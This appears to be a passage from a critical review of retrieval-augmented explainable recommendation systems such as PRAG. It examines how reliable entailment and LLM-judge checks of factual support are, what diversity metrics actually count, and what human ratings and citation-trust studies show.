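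In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) describe a fairly small model (4 billion parameters) that reasons about a document and a claim, labels the claim as grounded or hallucinated, and writes a justification that cites the document. To train it, they had a larger model write one claim for each of 86,024 web documents. Half the claims followed from the document, a quarter contradicted it, and a quarter added something it didn't contain. A strong model and a weak model then each judged the claims. After filtering out doubtful answers, the researchers trained HalluGuard to prefer the strong model's answers.

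The table shows how well HalluGuard and some other models agreed with human labels on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets, including RAGTruth by Niu and colleagues.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy, all 11 datasets | Balanced accuracy, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 85.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 84.3% |
| HalluGuard | 75.7% | 84.0% |
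| Qwen3-4B (HalluGuard before training) | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 50.9% |

HalluGuard matched GPT-4o despite being much smaller, but its special training added only about two points. Accuracy also depended heavily on the material. HalluGuard scored 89.3% on one dataset but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, where no model in the comparison scored above 61%.

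Newer models probably agree with people more often than these do. The judge that Fan and colleagues used in 2026 agreed with human annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But PRAG's checker was an older entailment model trained on MNLI. Xie and colleagues did not compare its output with human judgements of factual support, so its accuracy on recommendation explanations is unknown.

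Accepting a match with any review gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, and the mistakes were independent, an explanation with no support at all would pass against 50 reviews

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

of the time. The actual rate must have been lower, at least for the older models, because only 10.0% of NRT's hotel explanations passed in total. This is some reassurance about PRAG. Random mistakes by the checker can't plausibly explain a score of 80% on the same hotels if they let through at most 10% of another model's explanations.

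### Two measures that rank the same models differently

If two measures both track support, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Kabongo and Guigue scored the same explanations with a language-model judge and with an entailment model, and the two often disagreed. In four of the five product categories, XRec had the highest precision according to the judge and the lowest according to the entailment model.

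| Model | Precision, language-model judge | Precision, entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.3% | 10.4% |
| Att2Seq | 28.2% | 11.0% |
| CER | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| PETER | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| PEPLER | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| NRT | 11.1% | 24.8% |

The second ranking nearly reverses the first, with a rank correlation of −0.94, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. The correlation is also negative for sports equipment (−0.77), clothes (−0.71) and beauty products (−0.37), and positive only for toys (0.60). A single correlation across six models proves little, but four negative correlations out of five make it unlikely that both measures rank models by support.

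Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to how much of the reference each checker can use. The entailment model compares one generated statement with one reference statement at a time, while the judge receives the whole reference. Suppose the reference states that a phone case is slim and that it protects the phone, and XRec writes that the case protects the phone without adding bulk. Neither reference statement alone entails this, but a judge given both could accept it. Comparing statements one pair at a time would lower XRec's entailment scores most if it tends to combine or rephrase points, as its low scores for similarity of wording suggest.

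The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, may also have favored XRec, which generates its text with an earlier Llama model and so may write in a similar style. It was also one of the weaker checkers in the HalluGuard comparison. Kabongo and Guigue trust the judge more because its results vary less from category to category, but a steady preference for one model's style would also produce consistent results. Both measures find low support overall, as Kabongo and Guigue emphasize. However, the ranking matters more than the overall level of support when comparing models, and we can't tell which ranking is right without human labels for these explanations.

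Whether retrieval helped ERRA, a system that retrieves reviews and uses them to write explanations, also depends on which measure one believes. By Yang and colleagues' measure, ERRA did better than PETER on both the older Yelp data (77.5% against 70.4%) and the newer data (77.5% against 67.8%). By Zhang and colleagues' stricter measure, it did worse than PETER on Yelp (18.5% against 29.5%) and slightly worse on beauty products and video games.

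### Reviews that are wrong or fake

Even a perfect checker would establish only that an explanation agrees with the reviews. Guests make mistakes, although Yang and colleagues call past reviews "inherently factual". Someone who swam in August may report that an unheated pool is heated. Owners can also post flattering reviews of their own hotels or hostile reviews of a competitor's hotel. Xie and colleagues warn that people could use PRAG to generate fake reviews. If a booking site published these, PRAG could later retrieve them, and an explanation that repeated their claims would count as factual.

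If a single review is enough to support a claim, one fake review can get a false claim accepted. Requiring several reviews to agree would help. In the breakfast example, where 2% of customers complain, the chance that at least three of 50 reviews contain the complaint is about 8%, compared with 64% for at least one. But true details that are rarely mentioned, such as a slow lift, would fail too. The rule also offers little protection against someone who posts three fakes, or against a change such as the pool closing, which can make dozens of honest reviews out of date at once.

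### Whether a flawed score can still rank systems

Researchers who use these scores can reply that they don't need the exact rate of hallucination. They need to know which system hallucinates less, and an inaccurate score can show that as long as its mistakes affect every system equally. Let p be the share of a system's explanations that the evidence really supports, a the share of supported explanations that pass, and b the share of unsupported ones that pass. Then

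measured score = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose an entailment test accepts 80% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, regardless of which system generated them. A system with 30% of its claims supported would score 38%, and one with 80% supported would score 68%. The test understates the difference between the systems but ranks them correctly.

Entailment scores can rank systems in the wrong order if b differs between them. Suppose one system has 60% true support and the test passes 20% of its unsupported explanations (b = 0.2), so it scores 56%. Another has 40% true support, but its unsupported explanations usually combine something real with something invented, and the test passes 70% of them (b = 0.7). The second system scores 74% and appears better.

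PRAG may well resemble the second system if the test ran in the reversed direction. Its explanations start from real reviews, so even a sentence with an invented detail is likely to contain enough to entail some review. A model that writes from memory is less likely to benefit this way. The test's mistakes therefore probably favor PRAG, which would violate the condition for a fair ranking.

Still, the bias would have to be very large to account for the whole gap. On TripAdvisor, PRAG scored 80.1% and PETER 17.5%. If only 10% of each system's explanations were truly supported, and the test passed 80% of those, it would also have to pass 80% of PRAG's unsupported explanations but only 11% of PETER's. That is very hard to believe if the test is run in the usual direction. It is possible if the direction is reversed, but it would mean that PRAG's explanations nearly always contained something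 a guest had written and PETER's rarely did. That would still be an improvement, though a smaller one than a 63-point gain in fully supported explanations.

Evidence from a test that doesn't use entailment also favors retrieval. When Wang checked explanations against lists of attributes, PURE made far more errors without its graph. This measure has its own flaws, but it doesn't depend on the direction of entailment or on whether an entailment model penalizes extra claims.

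The smaller gaps are much less secure, including some that count against retrieval. SUM scored below PETER on Yelp, but this may not mean that a poorly trained generator can waste good evidence. SUM is a summarizer, so it probably combines points from several reviews more often than PETER does. If reviews had to entail the explanation, a test that checks one review at a time would understate SUM's performance. It would understate PRAG's less, because PRAG answers one narrow question. Part of the apparent advantage of PRAG's generator over SUM could therefore come from the test.

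A small amount of human labeling would settle most of the question of whether entailment scores track truth. People could split a random sample of explanations from PRAG, SUM and PETER into separate claims and check each claim against all the item's reviews. With 400 explanations per system, the margin of error for the share of fully supported explanations would be at most about five percentage points, which is small compared with the 42 to 63 points between PRAG and PETER on the existing test.

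## Whether grounding makes explanations more varied and informative

A bland explanation such as "the rooms are clean" can pass a check for factual support without helping anyone choose a hotel. Xie and colleagues argue that retrieval makes explanations more varied and informative as well as better supported.

### Why models write safe sentences

When a model trained on likelihood has no information that distinguishes one guest from another, its most likely prediction is whatever guests mention most. Suppose 30% of a hotel's guests write about the rooms, 15% about the staff, 10% about the pool, and the rest about dozens of smaller things. The model's best prediction for each guest is the rooms, even though that is wrong for 70% of them, so nearly every guest gets the same bland sentence. Xie and colleagues cite dialogue research that attributes replies that could fit any conversation to this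 kind of training.

Training is another reason current language models give bland answers. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers most consistently blame post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) cites evidence that the preference data from this stage favor typical answers.

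Bland sentences are also easy to support. In *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization*, Hosking, Tang and Lapata (2024) used "The hotel was a building" as the summary of every hotel in a set of TripAdvisor reviews. It scored 99.9% on the sentence-pair method of Laban and colleagues. "The rooms are clean and comfortable" scored 72% on a measure of how many of a hotel's reviews support a summary.

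Yang and colleagues call this problem the "diversity-factuality dilemma". In their example, an explanation that says a restaurant's food is good is safe but uninformative, while a more specific one about its pasta is a hallucination.

### What the diversity measures count

Researchers in this field mostly use five automatic measures. Three of them are simple ratios:

Distinct-1 = number of different words / total number of words

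Distinct-2 = number of different pairs of neighbouring words / total number of such pairs

USR (unique sentence ratio) = number of different explanations / total number of explanations

A hallucination can raise both Distinct-1 and USR. For example, the three explanations "the pool is great", "the pool is great" and "the staff are friendly" contain 12 words, 7 of them different, so Distinct-1 is 7/12, or 58%. Two of the three explanations are different, so USR is 67%. Replacing one copy of "the pool is great" with "our spa has saunas" raises Distinct-1 to 11/12, or 92%, and USR to 100%, even if the hotel has no spa.

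Distinct-1 also penalizes length. "The pool is great" scores 100% by itself, because it repeats no word. "The pool is great and the staff are friendly and the view is great" is more informative but scores only 9/14, or 64%. USR doesn't have this problem, but it counts "the pool is great" and "the pool was great" as two different explanations.

ENTR, or n-gram entropy, measures how evenly a model spreads its output over different words and phrases. For single words, the entropy is

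−Σ p(word) × log p(word)

where p(word) is the share of the text that the word takes up. The same formula gives the entropy of longer sequences, and ENTR is the geometric mean of the results. It is zero if a model only ever repeats one word, and it rises as the model uses more words and phrases. Nonsense raises it too. For a diner who usually writes in French, Yang and colleagues' model produced the words "difficileux" and "cocheureuse", which don't exist in French but would count as new words.

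MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection written by people. A language model converts each text into a vector, and similar vectors go into the same group. The score depends on how similarly the two collections are spread across the groups. Here it runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the generated texts are more like human writing.

These measures are calculated over a whole collection of explanations, so they don't depend on which hotel each explanation describes. If a system's explanations were randomly reassigned to hotels, every score would stay the same, even though many of the explanations would become false. Distinct, USR and ENTR measure variety, although Xie and colleagues present them as measures of informativeness. A varied set of explanations may be informative, but only if each one also fits its hotel.

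### What retrieval added in PRAG

The table gives the scores for TripAdvisor hotels. PRAG, SUM and Optimus share a retriever, and PETER+ receives a word from the guest's actual review.

| Model | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | USR | ENTR | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2Seq | 34.6% | 75.4% | 21.0% | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| NRT | 32.4% | 72.8% | 46.3% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| PETER | 26.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 10.1 | 2.3 |
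| PEPLER | 23.0% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| PETER+ | 42.6% | 81.9% | 31.5% | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Optimus | 32.8% | 77.0% | 92.1% | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| SUM | 18.7% | 61.0% | 94.7% | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| PRAG | 39.9% | 82.2% | 76.5% | 12.0 | 42.8 |

PRAG had the highest Distinct-2, ENTR and MAUVE on all three datasets. SUM had the lowest Distinct-1 of any model on all three, between 18.7% and 22.1%, yet SUM and Optimus had far higher USR than PRAG (92% to 99%, compared with 70% to 77%). SUM also scored below Att2Seq and NRT on both Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 on every dataset, which contradicts Xie and colleagues' statement that all three retrieval systems score higher on these measures than the models without retrieval.

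The word and sentence scores seem to cover different text, since a model can hardly have the least varied words and almost the most varied sentences in the same output. Only 21% of Att2Seq's hotel explanations were different from one another, and a repeated explanation adds no new word pairs. Its Distinct-2 could therefore be about 21% at most over the whole output, unless the unique explanations were much longer than the repeated ones. The reported figure is 75.4%, so Xie and colleagues probably calculated Distinct over smaller groups of text and averaged the results.

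This helps explain SUM's scores. A summarizer that combines several reviews probably writes long sentences, which reuse words like "the" and "and" but rarely match another sentence exactly. PRAG answers one narrow question, often briefly, and short answers are more likely to match. Between a quarter and a third of PRAG's explanations were repeats.

USR is the only measure on which all three retrieval systems beat every model without retrieval on all three datasets. The gain probably comes from retrieval, because different reviews in the input lead to different sentences in the output. But explanations with a higher USR aren't necessarily more informative. Optimus had a USR of 96.1% on Yelp, but only 11.5% of its explanations there passed the entailment test.

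PRAG's lead over SUM on the other measures must come from something other than the retriever, which the two share. The keywords are the most likely cause. PETER+ differs from PETER only in receiving one word, and this raised Distinct-1 by about 16 to 18 points and more than doubled MAUVE without any retrieval. But the word lowered PETER's entropy, while PRAG has the highest entropy of all, so PRAG's question-answering model may also have contributed.

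### Choosing what to write about

Later systems give the choice of topic a larger role. *Explainable Recommendation with Personalized Review Retrieval and Aspect Learning* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes ERRA, which retrieves sentences and also selects aspects, such as a phone's battery or a hotel's location. To find sentences, ERRA averages the vectors of a user's reviews and searches the whole training set for the three closest matches, then does the same for the item. To find aspects, it averages the vectors of the aspects mentioned in the item's reviews and finds the closest matches among the aspects the user has mentioned. An extra training penalty encourages the generator to use the selected aspects.

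Cheng and colleagues expected retrieval to make explanations more informative, but they mainly measured how similar the explanations were to the user's real review. Removing retrieval lowered BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, from 1.88 to 1.64 on Amazon phones, from 1.06 to 0.95 on TripAdvisor and from 0.73 to 0.71 on Yelp. Removing aspects instead lowered it to 1.76, 1.02 and 0.71. Retrieval contributed a little more than aspects on Amazon phones and TripAdvisor, but all the scores are very low on a scale of 100.

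Their examples are more specific than those of the older models, though not always accurate. One diner praised a restaurant's service and food and mentioned that it stays open until 3 am. NRT's explanation included only that the service is pretty good. ERRA's explanation covered the service, the food and the late hours, but described the restaurant as "open till dawn".

Yang and colleagues later measured how varied the explanations were from ERRA and from their own model, MAPLE. MAPLE doesn't retrieve anything in this test. In training, it learns to write about a given topic, such as seafood or service. When it writes an explanation, another part of the model predicts five topics the diner might care about. It then draws up to three of them at random, favoring the more likely ones, and averages their vectors to guide the sentence. Because a few topics dominate the reviews, Yang and colleagues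 adjusted the training to stop the model from always predicting those.

They also measured feature coverage, the share of all features, such as particular dishes, in the tested restaurants' reviews that appear anywhere in a model's explanations. The table gives the results for the older and newer Yelp data.

| Model | Coverage, older | USR, older | Distinct-2, older | Coverage, newer | USR, newer | Distinct-2, newer |
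|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2Seq | 5.5% | 34.8% | 80.2% | 1.2% | 25.3% | 87.8% |
| PETER | 6.2% | 26.3% | 81.9% | 1.5% | 27.2% | 86.7% |
| ERRA | 6.0% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% | 88.4% |
| MAPLE | 18.5% | 95.1% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 85.5% | 81.6% |

ERRA was hardly more varied than PETER on the older data, but it did better on the newer data. One reason may be that it compresses the three retrieved sentences into a single vector, so the generator never receives their words. The comparison may also contain a copying error, because ERRA has the same factuality and MAUVE scores on both datasets.

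MAPLE covered about three times as many features as PETER on the older data and four times as many on the newer data. It also had the highest factuality score, about 80% on both, but that score tends to rise with the number of topics, whether or not the extra details are true. These results show that choosing topics can make explanations much more varied without retrieval, but not that it solves the dilemma.

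MAPLE's lower Distinct-2 is another sign that this measure penalizes length. On the older data, going from one topic to four raised USR from 65.4% to 97.1% but lowered Distinct-2 from 83.0% to 66.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer sentences. A developer using only Distinct-2 would conclude that adding topics made the explanations less varied.

Yang and colleagues combined retrieval with topic choice in a few case studies. They used either MAPLE's explanation or PRAG's query to retrieve reviews, and GPT-4 wrote the final text. For an ice-cream shop called Sweet Jesus, the explanations based on PRAG's query described the queue or the speed of service to all four customers. Those based on MAPLE's explanation recommended unusual toppings, salted caramel, chocolate ice cream with marshmallows, and strawberry soft serve. Both sets may be supported, but the first would be nearly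 useless to someone choosing a dessert.

These cases are hand-picked, but a larger test gave a similar result. At least one of MAPLE's top three topics matched the diner's own review 71.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the topics of the three reviews that PRAG's retriever ranked highest. MAPLE has an advantage here because it was trained to predict topics. PRAG's query was trained to resemble the diner's review as a whole, and it had the higher average similarity to that review (0.44 compared with 0.30).

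### Whether better support comes from copying

Some of the gain in support from retrieval may come from copying, which researchers have studied in summarization. *FEQA* (2020) reports that models made more factual errors the more they reworded their sources. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked whether methods that improve support do more than increase copying.

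They measured copying by coverage, here meaning the share of a summary's words that also appear in the source. One task was to write a headline from the opening sentence of a news story. They sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a copy of BART on each group. Three people then judged whether the source supported each of 200 headlines per model.

| Model | Words found in the source | Judged supported |
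|---|---|---|
| Trained on the most reworded quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Next quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Next quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on everything | 76.1% | 83.3% |

The results of the four models trained on quarters of the data form a curve that shows how much support copying alone can provide. A method that improves support by more than copying does should score above this curve. Loss truncation, an existing method, drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, which often contain unsupported facts. It raised support from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised coverage to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest points on the curve gives about 87.8% support at that coverage, so copying can account for the whole gain.

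However, the trade-off isn't absolute. Ladhak and colleagues had all four models write a headline and trained a checker to choose the most reworded one that still seemed supported. The chosen headlines had 84.2% support and 64.6% coverage, making them slightly better supported and much less copied than the ordinary model's. When human judgements replaced the checker, support reached 98% with similar coverage, so supported rewordings were nearly always available but the checker sometimes failed to recognize them.

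Nobody has drawn such a curve for recommendation explanations. The natural baseline for PRAG is a system that quotes a sentence from the highest-ranked review. This baseline would probably do well on USR, MAUVE and support, since real reviews seldom repeat each other word for word. PRAG's automatic scores don't show that its generator adds anything to the baseline. The generator might help by combining points from several reviews or leaving out irrelevant details, such as who a sweater was for, but none of the scores measures that.

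### Selecting what is distinctive

Quoting a review doesn't guarantee an informative explanation, since many reviews are bland as well. Hosking and colleagues tried to retrieve opinions that are both common at a hotel and unusual elsewhere. Their system, HIRO, summarizes all of a hotel's reviews for any reader, so it doesn't need to predict one guest's interests. It sorts review sentences into a tree, with topics on the upper branches and sentences of nearly the same meaning on the lower ones. Leaving out a smoothing term, it then scores each branch by

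score = share of this hotel's reviews that mention the opinion / average share across all hotels

If 60% of the reviews mention clean rooms and the average is 55%, clean rooms score 1.1. If 30% mention a rooftop pool and the average is 3%, the pool scores 10. A language model then writes the summary from the sentences on the highest-scoring branches. Similarly, PRAG subtracts the average query, and PURE favors specific facts over popular ones.

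To evaluate the summaries, Hosking and colleagues used prevalence, which measures how many of the hotel's reviews support each sentence, and genericness, which measures how many summaries of other hotels support it. Their combined score is

adjusted score = prevalence − 0.5 × genericness

| Hotel summaries | Prevalence | Genericness | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat, an older summarizer | 48.3 | 70.9 | 12.9 |
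| Written by people | 44.3 | 50.2 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B with eight random reviews | 41.3 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B with HIRO's selection | 44.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

CopyCat produced the best-supported summaries, but also by far the most generic ones. Mistral's summaries were better supported and less generic when HIRO selected the evidence than when Mistral was given eight random reviews. With the same language model and two other ways of selecting sentences, genericness was 36.3 and 39.2, so the choice of evidence affects genericness even when the generator stays the same. On Amazon products, HIRO again reduced genericness, from 17.6 to 9.4, but prevalence also fell slightly, from 17.3 to 15.3. Some loss of prevalence is hard to avoid because distinctive opinions are rarer by definition.

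In a small human study, readers preferred HIRO's summaries to those from random reviews for both accuracy and detail. An entailment model classified 91.8% of HIRO's sentences as supported by at least one retrieved sentence. That figure is probably too high, because Hosking and colleagues counted entailment in either direction, so a sentence with an added claim could still count as supported.

### Whether retrieval widens or narrows current models' answers

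Lewis and colleagues found that retrieval made BART's quiz clues less repetitive. Two recent studies of larger models reach opposite conclusions about whether retrieval still does this.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that retrieval widens the range of claims. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, with and without passages from web pages. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and treated two claims as the same if each entailed the other. To measure variety, they used

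diversity = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

where p is the share of claims with a given meaning. The result is an effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims give 4, but if one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the result is only about 1.2.

Without retrieval, the average diversity score was about 940. Retrieval raised it by about 657, or 70%. The gain tended to be larger for countries whose web pages were more varied (correlation 0.73). No model was as varied as the web pages. GPT-5 came closest at 2,621, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 search results per topic. The score also counts false claims, so a model could raise it by hallucinating. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered alongside factuality.

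Hu and colleagues found that standard retrieval usually makes answers less varied. They asked four models 200 open-ended questions, half general and half on political and social issues. They asked each question ten times and calculated what share of the claims in the ten answers were distinct. The table includes their own system, DIVERGE.

| Share of distinct claims | General, no retrieval | General, standard retrieval | General, DIVERGE | Political, no retrieval | Political, standard retrieval | Political, DIVERGE |
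|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.4% | 46.5% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 40.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.0% | 46.7% | 81.8% | 45.6% | 39.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.8% | 38.3% | 78.2% | 48.0% | 34.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.7% | 33.1% | 82.3% | 29.0% | 30.0% | 79.3% |

Standard retrieval lowered the share in six of eight cases and raised it slightly in the other two. Retrieving a more varied set of pages made little difference, because the models kept drawing the same points from them.

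The difference in prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. Wright and colleagues retrieved passages separately for each of 200 prompts and shuffled their ranking, so the models received varied evidence. Hu and colleagues repeated one question, so their standard system probably retrieved much the same pages each time. Retrieval seems to make the output more varied when different requests bring back different evidence, and less varied when they bring back the same evidence. For a hotel, the effect depends on whether the retriever can distinguish between guests. PRAG's retriever often could not do this before Xie and colleagues subtracted the average query.

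DIVERGE deliberately makes its answers differ. After each answer, it lists the viewpoints covered so far, picks a new one, searches for evidence about it and writes the next answer from what it finds. This greatly increased the variety of claims, while average quality fell by less than 2% compared with no retrieval. A language model judged quality, which covered accuracy, support from evidence and relevance. Asking GPT-5-mini for a list of ten different answers to the general questions also gave varied claims (83.9%), but quality fell from 4.58 to 3.42 out of 5.

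A recommender could work similarly by choosing a topic for each guest and then retrieving reviews about it, as in Yang and colleagues' case studies. But DIVERGE searches for any viewpoint it hasn't yet used, while a recommender should choose one that suits the guest. If ten guests all care most about breakfast, ten similar explanations about breakfast would be more useful than ten different ones. Even on open-ended questions, searching for new viewpoints sometimes led to poor answers. Of 30 low-quality answers from DIVERGE, 40% had drifted from what the user wanted and another 30% were too generic.

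## What human readers found

Automatic scores of variety can't measure whether people find an explanation informative, so Xie and colleagues had human raters compare PRAG's explanations with those of three other models. In their abstract, they report that the raters found PRAG's more informative. The raters' preferences only partly support this claim, and nobody asked them whether the explanations were true.

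### PRAG against three other models

On 150 test samples, raters compared PRAG with NRT and PETER, which don't use retrieval, and with SUM, a summarizer that shares PRAG's retriever. They judged which text was more fluent and which was more informative to the user. Xie and colleagues left out PETER+ because a real system wouldn't have the hint word it uses. They also left out Att2Seq and PEPLER for poor recommendation performance, which is an odd reason because the raters were judging the models' writing.

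The table gives PRAG's net wins, meaning the comparisons it won minus those it lost.

| PRAG compared with | Movies | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRT, fluency | +37 | +16 | +13 |
| PETER, fluency | +20 | +26 | +15 |
| SUM, fluency | +8 | +5 | +3 |
| NRT, informativeness | +28 | +1 | +3 |
| PETER, informativeness | −2 | +12 | +27 |
| SUM, informativeness | 0 | −6 | +5 |

It is hard to tell how large these differences are, because the paper doesn't make clear whether there were 150 samples per dataset or 150 in total, which would be 50 per dataset. A net win of 28 would be a mild preference in 150 comparisons (89 wins and 61 losses) but a strong one in 50 (39 wins and 11 losses).

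A sign test shows which differences are larger than chance would usually produce. If raters had no real preference, each comparison would be like a coin toss that adds 1 to PRAG's total or subtracts 1. After n tosses the total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √n, so a net win of d gives

z = d / √n

where n leaves out ties. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would come up by chance about 5% of the time. That takes a net win of about 24 in 150 comparisons or 14 in 50. In the next table, each cell gives z for n = 150 and then for n = 50.

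| PRAG compared with | Movies | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRT, fluency | 3.02 / 5.23 | 1.31 / 2.26 | 1.06 / 1.84 |
| PETER, fluency | 1.63 / 2.83 | 2.12 / 3.68 | 1.22 / 2.12 |
| SUM, fluency | 0.65 / 1.13 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.24 / 0.42 |
| NRT, informativeness | 2.29 / 3.96 | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.42 |
| PETER, informativeness | −0.16 / −0.28 | 0.98 / 1.70 | 2.20 / 3.82 |
| SUM, informativeness | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.49 / −0.85 | 0.41 / 0.71 |

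On informativeness, two of the nine differences exceed chance whether n is 150 or 50. They are PRAG's leads over NRT on movies and over PETER on Yelp. On fluency, two differences exceed chance if n is 150 and five if n is 50. None of the differences between PRAG and SUM comes close to exceeding chance.

With 18 comparisons, about one would pass this test by chance. Under a stricter threshold that accounts for this (z of about 3), only the fluency win over NRT on movies remains significant if n is 150. If n is 50, both informativeness wins remain significant.

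Either some comparisons were ties or the number of comparisons wasn't 150 or 50. Without ties, an even number of comparisons gives an even net win (89 minus 61, for example), but half of the 18 figures are odd. Ties reduce n and so raise z. If 14 of the 50 comparisons between PRAG and PETER on TripAdvisor were ties, the net win of 12 on informativeness would just pass. But Xie and colleagues don't report ties, the number of raters or how often raters agreed, and Xie's thesis reprints the results without them.

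Across the three datasets combined, PRAG's fluency total is +66 against NRT and +61 against PETER. Both totals exceed chance whether there were 50 or 150 comparisons per dataset (z of at least 2.9). On informativeness, the totals are +32 and +37, which exceed chance if there were 50 comparisons per dataset (z of 2.6 and 3.0) but not if there were 150 (z of 1.5 and 1.7). Against SUM, PRAG's informativeness total is −1.

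So the claim in the abstract is the weaker of the two findings. People probably found PRAG more informative than the older models, but nearly all of its advantage over NRT comes from movies, and most of its advantage over PETER comes from Yelp. The evidence for hotels is weak. PRAG lost narrowly to PETER on movies, and the published results don't directly compare SUM with the earlier models, although Xie and colleagues write that PRAG and SUM "almost invariably win" against those models on informativeness.

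### The question nobody asked the raters

PRAG's main advantage over SUM was supposed to be factual accuracy, and its explanations passed the entailment test 40 to 55 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. Yet raters found the two about equally informative. The real gap in accuracy may be smaller than the test results suggest, or raters may have been unable to see it. Human ratings of factuality could have helped to decide between these possibilities.

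Four conference reviewers' reports on the PRAG paper are public. Two of the reviewers asked why human raters had not judged factuality, and one of them added that human judgement would be more convincing than the entailment model's. A third questioned whether entailment was the best way to measure factuality. All four recommended accepting the paper, though two considered it a borderline case.

The researchers don't seem to have replied publicly. Co-author Julian McAuley's publication list links to the paper and the reviews but not to a response, and the published paper has no human ratings of factuality. One reason may be the amount of reading such ratings require. A hotel in the TripAdvisor data has about 51 reviews, so checking 150 explanations of different hotels against all of their reviews could mean reading more than 7,000, whereas a rater can judge fluency in seconds.

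Leaving factuality out also makes the informativeness ratings harder to interpret. "You get an amazing view of the city with unspoiled views" is more informative than "you get a view of the city", but only if it is true. A rater who doesn't know the hotel has no reason to mark the sentence down for "unspoiled" and may mark it up. A model could therefore score higher on informativeness by inventing specific details.

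### What readers can judge without the evidence

Someone who has never stayed at a particular hotel can tell whether an explanation is grammatical, makes sense and mentions something they care about. They can also catch an absurd claim, such as that the hotel is in a bathtub, but they can't tell whether a plausible detail, such as a heated pool, is true. Comparing two explanations side by side doesn't help, because either could be the accurate one.

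The human studies of question answering and dialogue in which retrieval did best avoided this problem. Lewis and colleagues let their evaluators look things up online, and Shuster and colleagues put a retrieved document beside each reply.

Other research suggests that people who lack such help are poor judges. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people saw a language model's answers one at a time, with either genuine or unfaithful explanations, and rated both kinds equally trustworthy. It also cites evidence that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation, whether or not it is correct. Showing the model's confidence adjusted people's trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because they still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar confidence scores.

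Experts may miss inaccuracies too. *HELM* reports a gap between how highly experts rated recommenders' explanations and how accurate those explanations were on an automatic check. It warns that users may accept compelling but inaccurate explanations and calls for mandatory checks before such systems are used.

### Citations and trust

A booking site could link each explanation to the reviews behind it. This would protect readers only if they opened the links and based their trust in the explanation on what they found.

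In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people assess the cited answers of four AI search engines. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and engines whose answers seemed more useful tended to cite less accurately. Four engines are too few to establish a general trade-off between perceived usefulness and accurate citation, and these four are long out of date.

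*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust. Each of the 303 participants typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote all the answers, and the researchers cut longer ones to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations were shown links to web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, and the rest were shown random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

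People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with valid citations more than answers with random ones, though Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none.

GPT-4 wrote its answers before the search took place, so the citations could not have made them more accurate. The links alone made readers trust the answers more. A hotel site could get the same effect by generating an explanation without retrieval and attaching a few reviews afterwards.

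Participants checked citations in just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976), and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked one. "Checking" only meant holding the mouse over a citation number until the web address appeared, so the share who would read a source must be lower. People planning a real hotel stay might take more care than participants paid two dollars, though a one-sentence explanation also gives them less reason to check.

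People also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but the data can't show which came first. People may have lost trust because the link looked irrelevant, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as Ding and colleagues' theory holds. Their analysis of the number of citations also appears to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the evidence for small differences is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

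### From good ratings to choices

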